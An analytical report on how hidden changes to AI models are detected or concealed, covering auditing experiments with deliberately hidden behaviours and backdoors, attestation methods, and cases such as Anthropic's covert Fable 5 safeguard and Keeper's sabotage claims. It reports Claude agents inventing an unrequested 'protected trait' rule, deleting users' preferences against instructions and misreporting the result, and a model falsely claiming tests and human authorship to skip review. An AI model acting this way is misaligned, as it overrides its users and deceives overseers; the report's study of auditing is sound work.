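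Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a regulator who got only one of ten accusations right would not be very convincing.

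The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a helper model to write many pieces of text, which the target model then continued without the usual user-assistant chat format. Outside that format, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. The tool counts as black-box because it does not use the model's internals, but users of an ordinary chat app could not do the same.

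White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They did little for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered the model's internal calculations to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise, so a better investigator might do better with the same tools.

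Across the three experiments, access to the weights helped auditors most when they could also read the training data or train the model themselves. Looking at the model's internal calculations alone gave mixed results. An undisclosed change that shows up in everyday answers is also much easier to find than one that appears only in special circumstances. In AuditBench, the agent using ordinary chat noticed an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

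Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect certain planted changes.

### Proving which configuration runs

A developer could instead prove to a regulator which configuration it uses, without publishing the weights, the system prompt or the filters.

Hardware attestation relies on a protected area of a computer chip, called a trusted execution environment. When software loads there, the chip calculates a short code from it, known as a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key that the developer cannot copy. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash.

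A regulator could use this in three steps:

1. Its experts inspect the full configuration in confidence and record its hash.
2. The developer runs the service on suitable chips, which issue signed statements of what they have loaded.
3. The regulator checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the one on record.

If the developer removed a filter, the new hash would not match the approved one. The regulator could also publish the approved hash, so that customers could check for a match themselves without learning how the filter works.

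*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version of this for a single safeguard. A developer puts a publicly known filter and a private AI agent inside the protected area, and all the agent's inputs and outputs go through the filter. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement containing hashes of the filter program and the answer, which proves that this filter handled this answer. But the agent is a secret input that the public hash doesn't cover, so the developer could replace the agent's model without changing that hash. A regulator who wanted to check the whole configuration would need the hash to also cover the model, the system prompt and the routing rules.

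Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics in place of trusted chips. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from swapping them later. For each answer, the developer then produces a proof that running those weights on that request gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

Proofs of this kind are still too slow for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues report that one method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Attestation is much faster, but it depends on whether the chip's manufacturer has made the protected area secure and whether the developer has the right hardware. Both methods need the developer's cooperation, so they are more useful as a condition of a licence or contract than as a way to catch a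 company that refuses to take part.

Neither method shows that a safeguard works. A signed hash can prove that a biological-weapons filter ran, even if the filter misses half of the dangerous requests. The hash also cannot reveal a change to contract terms or monitoring, which lie outside the software.

Neither method can prove that the developer runs nothing else. A developer could attest every answer from its public chatbot and still supply a defence agency with a version that refuses fewer requests. To rule this out, a regulator would need a complete list of the developer's deployments, perhaps obtained by checking its records of computer use, and would have to require attestation for each one.

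### Systems that outsiders cannot query

All the black-box tests require someone to send the system requests and read the answers. A journalist with a $20 subscription could do this with a public chatbot, but only someone with authorised access can test a model that runs on a classified network or that a company uses only internally.

The people most affected often cannot query the model. If a border agency used a model with looser safeguards to assess travellers, a traveller could not send the model 140 test questions. The agency's analysts could, but the agency would normally know about the change already and might have asked for it.

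## Cases in AI services sold to the public

In most known cases involving public chatbots and coding assistants, outsiders found the hidden change within days. They rarely needed a statistical test, because the developer had usually published a clue or many users had seen the system behave strangely.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard against using it for frontier LLM development, the work of building the most capable language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes three examples of such work from Anthropic's original system card: pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips.

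Fable 5's other new safeguards sent the user to an older model and told them so. Anthropic wrote that this one would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguard would "limit effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification". Anthropic also listed steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) as methods.

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run on 10,000 chips keeps stalling. With prompt modification, Anthropic's software would change the text the model receives, perhaps by adding an instruction to give only general advice. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, for example away from technical detail. PEFT trains a small set of extra weights without changing the main ones, so Anthropic could attach the extra weights for this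 engineer's request and leave them off for the next user's. The words "such as" left Anthropic free to use other methods too. Whichever it used, the engineer would get a fluent answer and might spend days following poor advice.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, a tester would need to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. But the effect on the targeted customers could be much larger than the average suggests. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. The true share would be lower if these organisations sent more traffic than average, as companies that build AI models probably do.

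### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In the passage Willison quoted, the company argued that enforcing this rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic explained in the revised card that it worried Claude could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It added that it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

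These are reasons to restrict the model, but they give little indication of why Anthropic hid the restriction. The company probably expected competitors to work around any block they could see, as attackers do.

Anthropic's public description of the safeguard weakens this argument. A rival laboratory with millions of dollars at stake could read the system card and check Fable 5's advice against another model's. The users most likely to be fooled were those with no reason to read the card, such as a student training a small model or a company whose work the safeguard had flagged by mistake.

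### How it came out

Readers of the system card exposed the safeguard on the day of release. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter quoted the passage about the safeguard 52 minutes after someone posted Anthropic's card there. The early complaints quoted the card, and nobody is publicly known to have detected the safeguard from Fable 5's answers alone, although some press accounts say that users discovered it by testing the model.

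Press accounts also disagree about what the safeguard did. Some describe a switch to a weaker model, which is how the later, visible version works. Anthropic's revised card describes the original as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that the company altered how the same model worked while it was answering. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a blog post by mkotlikov, instead presents the bad answers as Claude's own choice, describing a model that would "silently sabotage its own performance" when it decided that a request might compete with Anthropic. The post was right that Fable 5 would neither refuse nor announce a switch. But Anthropic made the decision to weaken the answers, since prompt changes, steering vectors and extra weights are all imposed on a model by its developer.

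### The critics' case and the reversal

Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought the safeguard undermined the basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells the user that it won't. Researchers had a further reason to object, because a hidden safeguard could corrupt their results. If a university group asked Fable 5 to program and compare two training methods, and the safeguard weakened the code for one, the group might wrongly conclude that this method doesn't work and publish the result. The group could guard against this only by checking all of the model's work independently, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

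Evaluation has the same problem. Someone measuring how well Fable 5 can do AI research would get too low a score and might conclude that the underlying model is less dangerous than it is. Anthropic could give selected evaluators a version without the safeguard, but independent researchers with ordinary accounts would still be measuring the model and the safeguard together.

Anthropic defended the safeguard as narrow and said it would not affect the vast majority of coding work. That does not answer the objection, because users who received a weakened answer could not know that they were among the exceptions. In the revised card, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had prioritised "robustness and coverage" in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, and that it still had to improve their precision. A classifier set to catch as many forbidden requests as possible also catches more innocent ones.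 Researchers whose requests are wrongly caught need to see a notice to know that they should appeal or use another model.

Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and on June 11 it published a revised card under which flagged requests go openly to an Opus model. thezvi noted that the company had reversed the concealment within 48 hours. It kept the restriction on frontier AI development. No regulator is publicly known to have penalised it over the episode.

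Anthropic replaced the original passage in the revised card and noted this in a changelog near the front. It kept a section on how the safeguard might affect the model's welfare, which shows some of the preparation behind it. Early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show what the company called apparent distress. Anthropic tracked this and launched a version that did not increase the signs of distress. It also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the main ones resolved by launch. Staff had therefore studied for some time how a hidden safeguard would affect the model, but the company still changed its mind within two days of hearing from users.

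### An open limit on Fable 5.2

Five months later, Anthropic announced a different limit on AI research. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that the company had restricted some abilities of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 during training. These included improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Anthropic aimed to keep the new model at about the level of the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas, and said that related abilities such as agentic coding had not suffered.

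Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. A limit in the weights therefore affects customers of both, including the vetted organisations that use Mythos. Every answer comes from the limited model, so the company also has no specific moment at which to notify a user.

Anthropic disclosed the limit, but outsiders still disagreed about its purpose. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks, the company faces extra requirements if AI doubles the pace of its progress. METR, the outside evaluator, had estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, and considers it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay below the threshold. This is possible, but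 he also reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met a day after the release, based on what it expected from future models, so weakening the model to avoid the requirements would have gained the company very little time.

### Claims that Claude sabotages code

In late November 2026, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the best-known complaints.

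Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generating models for pixel art, compared two models he had built with AI help. The one built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples. But he made only one attempt with each assistant, and Gemini's design may simply have been better. To show that Claude was treating machine-learning work differently, he would need to repeat the comparison several times and try both assistants on equally hard programming tasks unrelated to AI.

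The more detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of Keeper, an AI matchmaking company. He asked Gemini 4 Neon to audit the company's code, and it reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline drawn from Claude's work logs, staff messages and the code's history.

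According to this timeline, Keeper's head of machine learning said on October 20 that the system should keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. About an hour later, one of Claude's helper agents (separate AI processes that each do part of a task) labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded it by default. Half an hour after that, another added skin tone to the exclusions. On October 22, Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

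Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The rule discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both. Neither these members nor Keeper's managers knew that the system was ignoring what the members had written. On November 19, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included. The problem became public about five weeks after the first exclusion.

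In Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus said that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed some of the reports to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude can become too attached to rules it wrote for itself during long tasks. Arbus said this happened with several models, including Opus 5.5, which the Keeper code lists as a co-author, and that Anthropic was working to reduce it.

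### How good is the evidence of sabotage?

If Keeper's logs are genuine, they are good evidence that Claude acted against an instruction and misreported what it had done, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended this. One helper appears to have invented a rule, and later agents treated it as a requirement. The helper may have misapplied a familiar rule from American law, which bars employers and landlords, for example, from discriminating on protected traits. The same code also discarded preferences that mentioned features the matching model didn't track, such as freckles. That fits a clumsy filter better than a deliberate attempt to impose a view about race, since someone imposing such a view would have had no reason to discard preferences about freckles.

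Claude has also misreported its work inside Anthropic. The Fable 5 system card gives examples from the company's own use of Mythos 5. In one, Claude said it had tested work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review. Keeper was using a different Claude model, but these examples show that a model can misreport its work without plotting against the customer.

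The audit by Gemini 4 Neon adds little to the case for sabotage. Kozloski said he had simply told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That instruction makes an auditor more likely to interpret ordinary bugs, which all large codebases contain, as sabotage. Human auditors made the same kind of mistake in the sandbagging experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute. They knew that some models were hiding their abilities, and they wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Neon also summarised the timeline that Kozloski published as proof, so the timeline is not fully independent of the audit.

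Keeper could run a fairer audit by giving reviewers unlabeled code from Claude, other models and human programmers. It would ask the reviewers to find errors without mentioning sabotage, and human experts would judge how serious each error was. If reviewers called a quarter of Claude's errors deliberate but also a quarter of the human programmers' errors, the label would not be evidence of sabotage by Claude. Under this design, it would be reasonable to include Claude's main competitor as one of several reviewers.

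Mint reported that Kozloski had offered to show his evidence to independent researchers over a shared screen but had not released the logs behind the claim about the IQ model. The IQ complaint therefore has almost no published support, whereas the skin-tone complaint has some.

### Did the June episode make the claims easier to believe?

It probably did, though nobody appears to have measured this. Developers who suspected Claude of deliberately giving bad help with machine learning could, from June, cite Anthropic's own description of a safeguard that did this for some requests, which the company had never announced before. Critics had already called the safeguard sabotage, and many of the November complaints were about machine-learning work. Anthropic had also announced the training limits on Fable 5.2 less than three weeks earlier.

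The June episode also made Anthropic's denial harder to assess. Arbus said that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", but prompt modification and steering vectors can weaken an answer without training. He also said that Anthropic was not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work, which would cover those methods. A sceptical reader could still object that in June the company had intended to limit some users' work without telling them.

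But the claims became easier to believe without becoming equally more likely to be true. The June safeguard covered work on frontier language models, which is very different from filtering dating preferences. Anthropic also disclosed that safeguard the day it launched, so the episode is not a precedent for a company completely hiding a safeguard and then denying it. The developers' suspicion justified an investigation, but the evidence they have published doesn't yet show that Anthropic secretly changed anything.

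### Grok's edited instructions

In May 2025, someone at xAI added an instruction to the system prompt for the version of its chatbot Grok that answers people on the social network X. The instruction was to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's earnings.

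Users did not know about the edit, and by xAI's account neither did the people who should have approved it. The company said the "unauthorized modification" took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and broke its internal policies. Grok posts its answers publicly on X, so users noticed the same day. xAI explained what had happened the next day but did not name the person responsible.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch the answers around the clock. Publication made later edits easier to follow. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, journalists could see that xAI had removed a line from the published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But a published prompt is useful only if it is complete, and users still have to trust the company that Grok receives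 no other instructions.

### Meta's internal rules for chatbots

Meta's private rules for its chatbots differed from what the public would have expected, but it is not clear that Meta had recently changed them. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the chatbots could say. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and, in some circumstances, to give false medical information. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

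Parents and children using the chatbots did not know about these rules, which became public because Reuters obtained the document. There is no public record of how long each rule had applied. Testers could have found that a bot would flirt with a child's account, but without the leaked document they would not have known that this was policy rather than a fault.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. Meta lost its ability to shape the public reaction much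 faster than Anthropic did in June 2026, partly because the rules concerned children and partly because Meta had never published them.

### OpenAI's routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out an answer. Later that month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies had a different tone. In the technical data sent with the replies, some of them found a reference to another model whose name included the word "safety".

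OpenAI had told the public that it planned to switch models during conversations, but it did not notify users each time it did so. Within days, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the company was testing the system, that it switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI kept the system. Many users were angry because they had paid for access to GPT-4o and felt that the company was deciding for them which emotional conversations GPT-4o could handle.

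A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had said it would send requests with signs of cybersecurity misuse to the less capable GPT-5.2. Programmers doing ordinary work then complained on OpenAI's public forum for bug reports that they were getting GPT-5.2 without being told. Within days, OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged some users wrongly. It also worked on in-product notices and let security professionals verify their identity to regain access.

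A general announcement did not prevent complaints in either case, because users wanted to know whether the safeguard had affected their own request. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026, although it had gone further by weakening the answers themselves.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint in October, they alleged that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards against self-harm before his death.

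The family relied on changes in OpenAI's guidelines. The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model in its new Model Spec to keep talking with users who raised the subject and to encourage them to seek help. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care in risky situations. The family says that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen messages a day in January to about 300 in April.

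OpenAI denies it caused his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its protections. There is also a reasonable argument for the guidelines, since a person in crisis may feel abandoned if a chatbot refuses to talk. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI knew the change was dangerous and whether the change contributed to the death.

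These changes were probably not secret, since OpenAI published the Model Spec and anyone could have compared the versions. But few parents would have done so, and the family's lawyers drew public attention to the changes 17 months after the first and eight months after the second. A change can stay practically unknown for that long when users aren't told about it and nobody has a strong reason to compare the old and new documents.

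### How the cases came out

| Case | Exposure channel | Time to exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Readers of the system card | Same day | Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days |
| Keeper's sabotage claim, November 2026 | Customer's logs and an audit by a rival model | About five weeks | Anthropic denied sabotage; the claim remains unproven |
| Grok, May 2025 | Strange public answers | Same day | xAI published its prompts and promised stricter review |
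| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Leaked document | Unknown | Meta removed the passages; officials investigated |
| OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats, September 2025 | Users noticed tone and technical data | Days | OpenAI explained the routing and kept it |
| OpenAI's routing of cyber requests, February 2026 | Programmers' complaints | Days | OpenAI admitted errors and worked on notices |
| Raine v. OpenAI, October 2025 | Lawyers compared published guidelines | 8 and 17 months | OpenAI denies liability |

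Like Grimes's sample, the table contains only cases that were exposed, so its short times do not mean that most secret changes are exposed quickly. If developers made 100 secret changes in a year and users found ten within a week but never found the other 90, exposure within a week would look typical. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so no change to it could yet have stayed secret for five years.

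The table is also biased towards changes that are easy to notice. Grok posted its strange answers in public, and OpenAI's routing affected people who used a particular model every day and knew its style. A developer that slightly weakened its answers for a few suspected competitors, and left this out of its system card, would leave much less for outsiders to find. In four of the seven cases, the developer had published the policy or announced the change, so these cases are weak evidence of how long a developer that published nothing could keep a change secret.

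## Cases in AI systems supplied to governments

Outsiders cannot query a model on a classified network, so they learn about the AI systems governments use from developers' announcements, court records, press reports and contracts released under FOIA. Most of these sources describe what the parties agreed to or wanted, and contain much less about how the models behave.

### Claude Gov and its looser rules

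In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security agencies, and said that they refuse less when working with classified information. The Department of Defense had been using them since March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The public therefore learned of the models about three months after the department started using them.

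The order, from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department, gives the fullest public account of how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from the ordinary ones.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | A dedicated model that, by Anthropic's account, refuses less over classified material |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
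| Usage policy | General restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic's public page about its exceptions gives only foreign intelligence analysis as an example. When the company first described such exceptions in 2024, it said its restrictions on malicious cyber operations still applied. That statement doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pentagon policy, because a lawful military operation may not be "malicious" in Anthropic's sense. But someone who had read only the public pages would have been unlikely to guess that the Pentagon could use Claude for hacking. The court published this detail because Anthropic had sued the government over something else.

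The usage policy is only a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A developer in that position could not tell the public how its model was being used.

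In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Staff could see the refusals and so could complain about them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought anyone had added the limits maliciously.

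### The demand for all lawful uses

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Pentagon's AI platforms. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

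Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon answered that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

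The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

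Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

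In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

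Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reported that the department still planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30.

The second designation is still in force. It rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation two to one. Unlike Lin, the majority concluded that the government had acted because of the contract dispute,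 not Anthropic's public statements.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

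### A customer's fear of hidden changes

Pentagon officials said they worried about a secret change to Anthropic's models and could not trust the company to keep them intact. Their four-page justification relied on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The government later gave up most of this argument, and by August nobody disputed that Anthropic lacks such access once Claude is running in a national-security system. Lin wrote that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

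Anthropic could still train a restriction into a new version before delivering it. The appeals court took this risk seriously. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" such a change to Claude's design. The fear has some technical basis, since auditors who had a model's weights often failed to find planted behaviour in the experiments described earlier. But this difficulty applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession supports testing all suppliers' models but gives little reason to exclude one company.

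The appeals court's reasoning also affects suppliers' incentive to be open. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, but that did not protect it. A supplier might therefore decide to abandon such limits or mention them as little as possible. But hiding a limit from the Pentagon would be reckless, because the government could then sue under the False Claims Act.

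Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The appeals judges doubted that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation, noting reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Investors evidently did not abandon Anthropic after it openly refused the Pentagon, but this doesn't show how they would treat a developer that had secretly agreed.

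### "Minimal refusal rates"

The best evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model with a lower refusal rate came from records that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act with the help of the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The more than 400 pages concern the military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI signed its deal in June 2025, and the other three signed theirs in July. Each deal was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

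In September 2026 the site published the most disputed document, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* explains that the list of what OpenAI had to deliver included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that are designed for national-security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify a rate or which requests the models should stop refusing.

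When the reporters asked whether this was the final contract, a Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped answering. Days after the first retraction, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

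OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The company also says it has never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI had still not published the full contract by September 13, when TechRadar covered the dispute in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. No corrected document appears to have come out since.

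### Was the clause ever in force?

OpenAI may well be right. Agencies handle many versions of a contract and can release the wrong one, and the company's denial would be hard to defend on a technicality if it were false. If the signed contract did contain the phrase, anyone who obtained it could prove that OpenAI had lied.

However, several facts suggest that the released text is the final version. The request covered only final contracts and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day, but the released text could still be an earlier draft with the same number. The lawyer's first answer is also some evidence, although a lawyer who relied on the Pentagon's files could have repeated the Pentagon's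 mistake.

The Pentagon's statement is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if a signed version from early February had contained the phrase and a later version had replaced it. OpenAI did sign a later version on February 27, which extended its services to classified networks. That version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it.

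The heading remains, but outsiders cannot read the text now under it. The public evidence does not favour either account strongly enough to settle the matter, though the signed contract would settle it.

The phrase is also ambiguous. A developer could reduce refusals by teaching a model to summarise a violent intelligence report, which few people would object to, or by teaching it to help with almost anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the site that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her reading goes beyond the wording, because a model that rarely refuses can still be subject to classifiers, monitoring and contractual limits. The vagueness could also hurt OpenAI if it had accepted the clause, because a contractor that wants to blame the government for a design must show that the government approved reasonably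 precise specifications.

The draft was rejected, but it still shows what the Pentagon asked for. The public found out about seven months later, and only because of a lawsuit.

The other documents show the companies and the Pentagon working closely together. The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and to forecast the risks of future ones, and in return could receive briefings on military missions. The February 27 version of OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the government to release those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

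### What OpenAI chose to publish

The day after signing its agreement, OpenAI published several of the clauses and defended them in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit systems. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, operate its own "safety stack" (the classifiers and other safeguards around a model), and keep security-cleared staff involved.

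OpenAI also contrasted itself with unnamed rivals that had reduced their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This description fits what the court later published about Claude Gov. OpenAI promised that it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

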